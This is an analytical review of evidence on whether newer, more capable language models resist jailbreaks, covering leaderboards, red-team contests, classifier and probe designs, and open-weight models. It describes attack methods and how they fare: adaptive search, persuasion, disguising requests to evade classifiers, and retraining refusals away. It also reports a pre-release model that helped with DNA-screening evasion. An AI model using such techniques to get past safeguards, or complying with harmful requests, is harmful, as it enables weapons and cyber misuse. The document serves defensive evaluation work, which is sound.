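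These results apply only partly to frontier systems. A few exceptions are enough to show that size does not guarantee robustness, and there is no obvious reason this would change for larger models. The numbers are much less likely to apply. The largest model that Howe and colleagues trained adversarially had 11.6 billion parameters, and a trend measured below that size may change or stop above it. Trends among very small models are even less useful as a guide, because they partly reflect whether a model can follow a complicated prompt or write a coherent answer, both of which frontier models can do easily.

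Classification is also a simpler problem than refusal. An attacker only has to change one decision about an email or a review, while a jailbreak often has to keep the model complying throughout a long, accurate answer. The attacks in Howe and colleagues' experiment add strings of mostly meaningless text, so the experiment provides little evidence about persuasion, role-play or long conversations. Their strongest attack needs access to the target's internals, which outsiders do not have for a closed model. The experiment applies more directly to the classifiers that developers place around their models, because these make the same kind of decision and are often fairly small. For these classifiers, the findings suggest that a developer with a fixed budget should consider more adversarial training before paying for a larger model.

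## Do newer models resist attack better than older ones?

Newer models often resist known attacks better than the models they replace, but in 2026 tests some releases did worse than their predecessors. Resistance often depended more on which company built a model than on when it was released. These tests are less controlled than the scaling experiments, so they can show whether products are getting harder to break, but seldom why. They do, however, cover the systems that attackers face.

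### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues tested the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies. They prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half were technical requests with no stated purpose, which outside experts reviewed to check that they were realistic and hard to justify as ordinary research. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

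The researchers used 1,000 random combinations of techniques from their jailbreak library and 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer chose. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests in a field. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on another 24. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72 and applied the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

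| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The dollar figures are much less certain than the ranking. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity. The technical report gives $206 for the same field because its stricter calculation discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,000 minimum for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search also found nothing, so that minimum does not measure how strong a particular model's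 safeguards are.

Release date does not explain the ranking. Timm and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no universal jailbreaks for either. Both predecessors are older than Grok 4.5, which did worst. The test can't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI improved between releases, since both generations got the best possible result.

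The test could detect a change only in the Grok line. Among the expert attacks, 10 were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. But in the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and it had more overall under random search. If a general improvement in understanding had made Grok 4.5 more robust, it should have helped outside biology too. An improvement in one field looks more like the result of specific work on biological misuse, although Timm and colleagues do not report what SpaceXAI changed.

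Grok 4.5 was also good at recognising harmful requests. When the researchers asked it to classify the 360 plain requests, it labelled 359 as harmful or declined to classify them. Yet when they sent it each plain request ten times, it gave harmful help at least once for 15 of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for one request, and Fable 5 for none. A model can therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. This is a problem for the capability view, which attributes most jailbreaks to a failure of recognition, although a jailbreak may also hide harm that the model would recognise in a plain request.

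Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a layered system with ChatGPT Agent that July. This explanation and a similar one from the UK AI Security Institute are plausible, but neither is based on a measure of each company's work.

A company can also release a more capable model without fixing a publicly known weakness. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak written for one model worked unchanged on its successor, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

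FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. A model meets it if nobody can reliably get harmful help in the five fields by using the listed techniques or easily discovered combinations of them. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several leading developers already use and have described publicly, such as filtering requests and answers and monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals. A model that fails lacks protection that other companies have shown to be practical. Passing is weaker evidence about a model's safeguards, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm. The standard is useful mainly as a minimum that a government could require before buying a system.

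### What zero in 1,000 rules out

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks does not show that none exists. Suppose that a share p of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none of them is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

The largest value of p that is reasonably consistent with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

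A shortcut for this calculation, the rule of three, puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at about 3/n after n trials with no success. A true rate of 0.3% would mean that about one combination in 330 is a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's library allows more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample was representative, 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist without the test finding any.

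The result still supports the ranking. Random search succeeded 6.3% of the time against Grok 4.5, which is 21 times the upper limit for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.8% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is six times that limit. The expert attacks also support the ranking, although the rule does not apply to them because they were not a random sample. Of these attacks, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and none were universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

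The calculation assumes that the researchers would have recognised a universal jailbreak if they had tried one. In a hand-checked sample of answers, the automated judges missed about 24% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. All the real successes in that sample came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rate of missed successes against the more robust models is unknown. The 0.3% limit also applies only to fixed combinations from FAR.AI's library, and an adaptive attacker is not limited to those.

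### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, the company that ran the 2025 contest for AI agents, covers chemical and biological misuse in 54 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds against each model, instead of looking for universal jailbreaks. The attacks take either a single message or a whole conversation. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that they do not end up in training data.

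The newest results, from November 2026, cover three models released within two days of each other. The last two columns show what the formula for repeated attempts gives for 50 attempts.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% | 81% |
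| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% | 96% |

Google released Gemini 4 Neon one day after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, yet a single attempt at chemical misuse is about four times as likely to succeed against Neon. By 50 attempts, the ratio falls below two. Astra's advantage is therefore large when an attacker gives up after a few tries, but it becomes rather small if the attacker is willing to spend an afternoon trying.

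The figures for 50 attempts assume that the attempts are independent, and a test by the evaluation company Arena shows that this assumption can lead to large overestimates. According to the Chinese technology news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Arena ran 735 dangerous requests five times each on 15 open-weight models acting as agents. The models complied in about 15% of runs. If the runs had been independent and every request equally difficult, the models would have complied at least once with about 56% of the requests, but they did so with only 28.8%. The least resistant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once with 68.3% of the requests, compared with the 95% predicted under the same assumptions.

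Arena only repeated the same requests, without any jailbreak. Someone who changes the attack after each failure should succeed more often, so 51% and 95% are rough guides to the effect of persistence rather than forecasts.

In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, success depended heavily on who was attacking. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8% per message. But only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, 94% of people would succeed within 100 messages, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Many may have sent only a few before giving up, and some attacks need several messages, but the gap is hard to explain without large differences in skill. Most users would probably succeed far less than 2.8% of the time, and the best attackers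 far more often.

Attack success rates in the contest ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In the GPT-5.6 family, Terra was a cheaper and less capable model than Sol. If OpenAI still uses the name that way, the most robust model in the contest was not OpenAI's most capable. The tracker's overview ranks models by how often attacks succeed and gives no correlation with capability scores. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between OpenAI's two November releases, where the more capable Astra did slightly better than Sol in both fields. That fits the view that more capable models are more robust, but OpenAI may also have given Astra more safety training.

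### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tried to account for over-refusal in a single score, the Safety Index, which it introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. Four of its five tests are versions of public benchmarks. The company developed the fifth, which checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques.

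Artificial Analysis plots both the Safety Index and the refusal rate against its measure of model intelligence. Neither plot can isolate the effect of capability, because the company tests open and closed models differently. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever classifiers those include, and runs open-weight models itself without separate safety classifiers. This is realistic, since an attacker can also run open-weight models without them. But the most capable models are mostly closed, so a rising line on either plot could reflect their classifiers rather than their intelligence. Plotting the open-weight models separately would remove that problem, although differences in refusal training would remain.

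The index also leaves out most of the cases that require difficult judgement. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, self-harm and child abuse. It omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where people disagree about the right answer, and data privacy, where the answer depends heavily on context. This first version also excludes non-consensual sexual imagery and the misuse of a model's tools. Developers have worked hardest on some of the harms the index covers, and a model can often recognise those from the subject alone. A better understanding of context should help most with the cases the index leaves out, so even a flat line would be only weak evidence against the capability view.

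### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, gives the clearest sign that a newer model can be easier to break. It tested automated attacks on three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks, which covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety.

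All three models faced two kinds of attack. In the adaptive search, the attacking model wrote several versions of a prompt, dropped the weaker ones and refined the others based on the target's responses. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model reframed the request once, without seeing any response. Five judge models from different companies then assessed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

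| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success of persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Success of both combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Share of attempts that received any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success of adaptive search, responses only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success of persuasion, responses only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

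Fable 5 was clearly more robust than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 did worse than both. Each model faced more than 15,000 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences. Fable 5 did best however many judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded, but Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when Franco required only one or two votes. One judge confirmed only 20% of the apparent successes, while the others confirmed 58% to 67%.

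Franco concludes that the models resist adaptive search about equally well once they respond, and differ mainly in how they handle persuasion. This is only partly convincing, because Fable 5 may have given no response to the most obviously harmful prompts, which would leave it with a different and harder set than Opus 4.8 answered. An attacker also gains nothing from an empty response, so the success rate over all attempts measures protection better than the rate among responses alone. Fable 5 responded to little more than half of its prompts, so it could be blocking many harmless requests too, but the study did not test these.

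A bigger problem is that Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success in both kinds of attack by a similar amount, whereas the increase was about 18-fold for persuasion and less than twofold for adaptive search. But a better attacker might help persuasion more, because a single attempt at persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes the prompt, while an adaptive search can recover from a badly written prompt by trying again. Repeating the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done so. It is therefore plausible that Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade, but how much easier is very uncertain.

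The changes within categories are harder to attribute to the attacker, because some went in the opposite direction. The success rate of adaptive search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1, even though the attacker used against Fable 5.1 was newer. For cybersecurity requests, the success rate across both kinds of attack was 9.2% against Opus 4.8, 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1, so most of the improvement over Opus 4.8 remained. On requests about psychological manipulation, by contrast, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers 45.6% of the time.

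Changes in safety training, classifiers or policy could easily make a model much more resistant to attack in one field and much less resistant in another, particularly as Anthropic gives the Fable models extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity. Greater general capability would not obviously have this effect. An organisation that tested Fable 5 and assumed the results also held for Fable 5.1 could be badly wrong about the risks that matter to it.

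Franco also tested older techniques that encode a request, split it up or wrap it in a fixed template. Across about 47,000 attempts on each model, these succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Such attacks once worked well, so developers have made progress against them. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that change how a request appears in context, and the adaptive ones usually worked within the first step or two.

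### Old jailbreaks on new models

0DIN, a programme that pays researchers to report jailbreaks, runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model on the day of release. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that across three successive Anthropic models, 130 still worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

The last figure, 11, is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026, before 0DIN had finished testing it. Hall does not report what share of the catalogue the testers had tried by then, so some of the fall from 91 to 11 may be due to the shorter test. This problem does not affect the 30% fall from 130 to 91.

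Even a complete count would mainly measure resistance to old attacks. Developers can train a model on jailbreaks that researchers have reported, or add a classifier that detects them. The model might then block every known attack and remain just as vulnerable to new ones. The counts are still useful, because most people who want to misuse a model will start with existing attacks. But they are poor evidence that greater capability made the newer models more robust.

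Franco's results partly support this trend. Attacks written for the experiment also succeeded less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, but their success rate fell by about half, while 0DIN's count fell by 88%. Patches for known attacks and the shortened test could both explain 0DIN's larger drop.

0DIN counted 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the same model. Both findings can be true because the two organisations counted different things. FAR.AI required an attack to succeed on at least 75% of requests in one of five very dangerous fields, which are also the fields that developers defend most heavily. 0DIN's count could include jailbreaks that work on only a few requests or on less dangerous subjects.

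### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol conflict more sharply. FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak in any field, including cybersecurity. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests.

The difference in attackers probably explains most of this. FAR.AI used only static attacks, while the Institute's experts could revise an attack after each failure. The experts could also use inside information about the safeguards to tell which part of the system had stopped an attempt and why.

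The organisations also set different tasks. FAR.AI scored text answers in a chat, while the Institute also checked whether its jailbreaks kept working when the model acted as an agent on long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI considers these long tasks the more important case, because a serious cyberattack usually takes dozens or hundreds of steps. If every step needed a new jailbreak, the attack would quickly become impractical.

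Timing may explain some of the difference, because FAR.AI tested the released product, which included OpenAI's fixes for the jailbreaks the Institute had reported. But the Institute expected to find similar jailbreaks, so the fixes probably did not remove the underlying weakness.

The results for GPT-5.5 also conflicted. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, although the Institute had earlier developed one for cybersecurity in only six hours. Here too, OpenAI had updated its safeguards before FAR.AI's test. The results suggest that both models are well protected against people who recombine familiar techniques, but not against experts with inside information. They do not show how long a skilled outsider without that information would need to develop a universal jailbreak.

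Tests by FAR.AI and the Institute do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust than GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no successful attack on either model. The Institute broke both within hours, but the times are hard to compare because it had unusually detailed access to the newer system. OpenAI tested the models' own resistance by switching off the surrounding safeguards and using attackers that adapt over a conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5, despite being substantially more capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI treats this result as a rough indication, because it was still changing the test's design and the results vary more when attackers have many attempts.

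## Does the model refuse, or the filters around it?

Many recent gains in robustness come from classifiers, which can stop a harmful answer whether or not the model would have refused. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood every attack in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, both have classifiers around them. Their results show that the products are hard to break, but not whether more capable models refuse better. To test that, testers have to switch the classifiers off or study models that have none.

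Some of the gains come from the models themselves. GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor on the jailbreak tests, which OpenAI ran without its classifiers. But where researchers have measured both layers, the classifiers have usually provided most of the protection.

### How the layers combine

An attack succeeds only if the model complies and every classifier misses it. If the model complies with a share m of attacks, and the classifiers miss a share c of those, the share that succeeds is

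m × c.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested each layer of safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's system, using a sample of prompts from a red-teaming programme on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no refusal training, and about 14% against one with it. Adding a classifier that screens requests cut this to 2%, and also adding one that screens answers cut it to 0.5%. In this test, m was about 14%, and c was 0.5/14, or about 3.6%.

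When c is that low, even large changes in the model barely change the attack success rate. It would rise from 0.5% to 1% if the model complied twice as often, and fall to 0.25% if it complied half as often. Someone who could test only the finished product would need thousands of attempts to detect either change.

The sample probably makes refusal training look weaker than it is. Red-teamers wrote the prompts to get past classifiers, often by rewording a question until it seemed harmless, and a model is unlikely to refuse such a question. But refusal training also did poorly on a separate set of chemical weapons jailbreaks. The researchers first removed prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training. Of the remaining prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded against it with classifiers added.

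### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

The written rules behind these classifiers, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list permitted and prohibited content. In chemistry, for example, they permit explaining school lessons and prohibit helping to produce restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes example requests and answers of both kinds. Software then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, while another model invents new attacks. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless text to the training data so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything that mentions chemicals. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

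Greater capability helps a classifier. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks. This matches Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models learned more from the same safety training on other classification tasks.

A classifier that reads answers has to judge them while they are still incomplete, because users see the text as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues had to deal with this problem when they trained the cheapest part of the 2026 system, a detector known as a probe. After each fragment of text, the probe computes a weighted sum of numerical signals inside the main model. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same paragraph, and if every fragment counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful.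 The researchers therefore weighted each fragment t in proportion to

exp(zₜ),

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 fragments. A higher score means that harm is more likely. A fragment that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe incurs almost no penalty for a low score on the shared opening but a heavy one for a false alarm, so it learns to wait for clear evidence.

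The probe monitors all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then bases its decision on a combined score:

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In tests on recorded jailbreaks, a combination of this kind did better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. This only partly answers Gleave's concern that a detector reading the model's internal signals may fail on the same prompts as the model. The researchers compared the probe's mistakes with those of other classifiers, not with the model's own failures to refuse.

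A probe also makes it harder to separate the model from its filters, because it can use only the information in the model's internal representations of the conversation. A more capable model might give the probe clearer signals, which could make the product more robust without making the model any more likely to refuse. Testing this would require comparing probes on weaker and stronger models.

### What the classifiers cost and how they fared

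The 2025 classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues compared their version of that design with three newer ones. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Added computation, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic blocked |
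|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest design adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run a model, compared with about 24% for the older design, if that figure still holds. Anthropic reports that the new design blocked 0.050% of traffic, down from 0.38% in 2025. But the researchers' own version of the older design blocked only 0.073%, so the redesign explains less of the drop than Anthropic's comparison implies. These figures don't measure how often the blocked requests were harmless.

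The ranking by robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the newest design were exactly as weak as the oldest, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The red-teamers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

The classifiers also protected different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest design, Opus 4 for the next two, and Sonnet 4.5 for the newest. Cunningham and colleagues judged that this hardly mattered when they compared the first two designs, because the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. If they are right, the improvement down the table is almost no evidence about whether the models themselves became better at refusing.

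Anthropic's best-known result on filters comes from a 2025 prototype. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get past it and obtain answers to ten weapons questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. An improved version blocked about 1.7% and stopped more of a sample of the red-teamers' prompts than the prototype had, although they had written those prompts to defeat the prototype.

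The system did less well in a public demonstration in February 2025. It held for five days against 339 people, who had more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Four of them then got past all eight levels of the challenge, one with what Anthropic counts as a universal jailbreak. The 2026 design did better in an invited programme. In an estimated 1,736 hours, participants found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover.

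Attackers usually get past classifiers by disguising a request or its answer, which can make the answer worse. One such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it from 74.2% to 32.3%.

### GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers switched off

A model can almost stop refusing without any visible change in the product. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, describes a case from the three weeks before OpenAI released that model in November. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether, and how well, an AI agent will help someone evade the screening that companies making DNA to order use to catch dangerous sequences.

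Earlier pre-release models, such as GPT-6 Astra, refused every request in this test with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October and about a week later received an updated variant that refused every request, also with the classifiers off. In the variants with full production safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request throughout. In terms of the formula above, m rose from zero to about 98% and then returned to zero, while m × c stayed at zero, so testing only the product would not have revealed the change.

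Capability doesn't explain either change. The early variant scored about 61% on a difficult virology test on which experts score 21.6%. GPT-6 Astra, which had refused everything, scored roughly three points lower than the early variant. The GPT-6.2 Astra variants all scored between about 59% and 62%, so the refusals returned with almost no change in measured ability.

OpenAI probably restored the refusals with further training, since the classifiers were off both times. But SecureBio says its variants share one underlying checkpoint (a saved set of parameters), so OpenAI could instead have changed the model's standing instructions. Either way, someone had to notice the problem and fix it. This supports the view that safeguards depend on investment, and shows that a developer can lose earlier progress from one model to the next.

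The early variant may have been less compliant than the 2.1% figure suggests. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, although SecureBio warns that the same help could transfer to dangerous sequences. OpenAI never released this variant to the public. The weakness would have mattered if it had, because an attacker can sometimes get past the classifiers and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers, which leaves the model's own refusals as the only protection.

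### Open-weight models

SecureBio's test measured whether the model refuses when someone asks openly. Refusing is much harder when someone uses a jailbreak. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI tested the latest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which is open-weight. When the researchers asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, K3.1 Pro complied 0.3% of the time. When they used a single reusable jailbreak, it complied with up to 99.4% of harmful requests.

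K3.1 Pro is also one of the most capable open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet it fails almost completely against one simple attack, which suggests that general capability is not enough to make refusals robust. Someone who believes capability does make refusals robust could reply that this attack requires more control over the model than an ordinary chat window allows, so the failure may have more to do with the attacker's access than with the model's understanding.

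That reply doesn't apply to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. It refused every direct request in *Security Stress Test*, but three attacks each succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. The most successful was the public jailbreak for its predecessor, which worked on every request, needed no special access and took about 15 minutes of effort. The other two took the researchers about 45 and 150 minutes to develop.

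FAR.AI ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added classifiers, and nothing there stopped the attacks. DeepSeek could still add classifiers to the service, but not to copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, but Claude Opus 4 lost much of its ability under the attacks designed to evade Anthropic's classifiers. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ, but it suggests that classifiers, besides blocking most attacks, may force the remaining attackers to use disguises that make the answers less useful.

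### Removing refusals by retraining

Someone who has a model's parameters can retrain or edit the model until it stops refusing, so they don't need a jailbreak. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the journal *CTC Sentinel* on terrorist misuse, calls the resulting models "abliterated". Researchers do the same when they need a model to carry out attacks, as in the experiments by Panfilov and colleagues and by Franco.

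Greater capability does not seem to protect models from having their refusals trained away, and it may make the problem worse. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from FAR.AI, reports that retraining could make leading models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google comply with harmful requests. Earlier FAR.AI work found that larger, more capable models can be even more vulnerable to some attacks of this kind. One possible reason is that more capable models learn more from a few examples, which would make safety training both more effective and easier to undo.

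The closed models in that study were vulnerable because their developers let customers retrain them. A company that offers this service can at least inspect the customer's training data and keep using its own classifiers to filter the retrained model. Nobody can impose either check on someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills by removing the relevant material from its training data. Refusal training leaves a skill in place and teaches the model not to use it, so a jailbreak or retraining can make the skill available again. Removing the material beforehand should leave less for an attacker to recover.

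Moonshot tried this with hacking. Its previous model, Kimi K3, had worried government testers in the United States and Britain. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. K3 was well behind the leading closed models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

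Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training text and practice tasks, but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model solved 81.0% of the tasks and a similar version without the filtering solved 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3% on the same test.

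The filtering therefore had a modest effect. The new model gained 47.7 points over K3 and would have gained 57.2 without filtering, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid releasing an open-weight model that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may have succeeded, since DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. But K3.1 Pro is still more than twice as successful as the model that had already worried the government testers.

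The effect was probably so small for two reasons. First, finding a flaw in a program uses many of the same skills as writing or repairing one, so a model that gets much better at coding will probably get better at hacking too. Second, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so removing material from the later training can limit what the model newly learns but would not erase what K3 had already learned. Filtering from the start of training might work better, particularly in biology, where some dangerous knowledge is more specialised and less useful for ordinary work.

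The UK AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that filtering can leave useful skills intact, but its doubts about how well the method works in practice still apply. An attacker might retrain the model on the filtered-out material, or give an agent documents to consult while it works. The most informative test would be to retrain K3.1 Pro on a small amount of hacking material and measure how quickly it catches up with the unfiltered version. If it needed only a few hundred examples, filtering would add little more protection than refusals do, but if it needed a large and expensive training run, filtering could protect an open-weight model against most people who download it.

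## Do stronger safeguards refuse more harmless requests?

Making a given classifier stricter also makes it block more harmless requests, so a robustness figure means little without the over-refusal rate. A better classifier can avoid some of these refusals.

### The threshold

A classifier gives each request a score, and a higher score means harm is more likely. The developer chooses a threshold and blocks every request that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

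*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic numbers to start from. Claude Fable 5 assessed the safety of each conversation right after responding, and flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic uses these assessments to monitor misuse, not to block answers, but the arithmetic is the same for blocking.

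Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width. If their centres are 3.1 standard deviations apart, one threshold gives exactly these two rates. The table shows what happens at lower thresholds, and what happens if an attacker finds a disguise that lowers every harmful request's score by one standard deviation.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the average harmless request) | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Disguised harmful requests blocked |
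|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 78% | 41% |
| 1.45 | 7% | 95% | 74% |
| 0.77 | 22% | 99% | 91% |

The disguise nearly halves detection at the highest threshold but barely reduces it at the lowest. A developer who worries about jailbreaks therefore has good reason to set the threshold low, but doing so blocks 22 times as many harmless requests. A better classifier would move the two curves further apart. With a gap of four standard deviations, it would catch 95% of undisguised harmful requests while blocking only 1% of harmless ones.

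### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it blocks. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 requests, 100 are then harmful and 99,900 are harmless. At the highest threshold in the table, the classifier blocks 78 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about 93% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. In general, the share of blocked requests that are harmful is

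πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of all requests that are harmful, d is the share of harmful requests blocked, and f is the share of harmless requests blocked. With this classifier, π would have to reach about 1.3% before half of the blocked requests were harmful.

Moving to the lowest threshold would stop 21 more harmful requests and block about 21,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one stopped. That may be worth it if answering a single harmful request could help someone start an epidemic, but it would be hard to justify for most kinds of fraud.

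### Testing with harmless look-alikes

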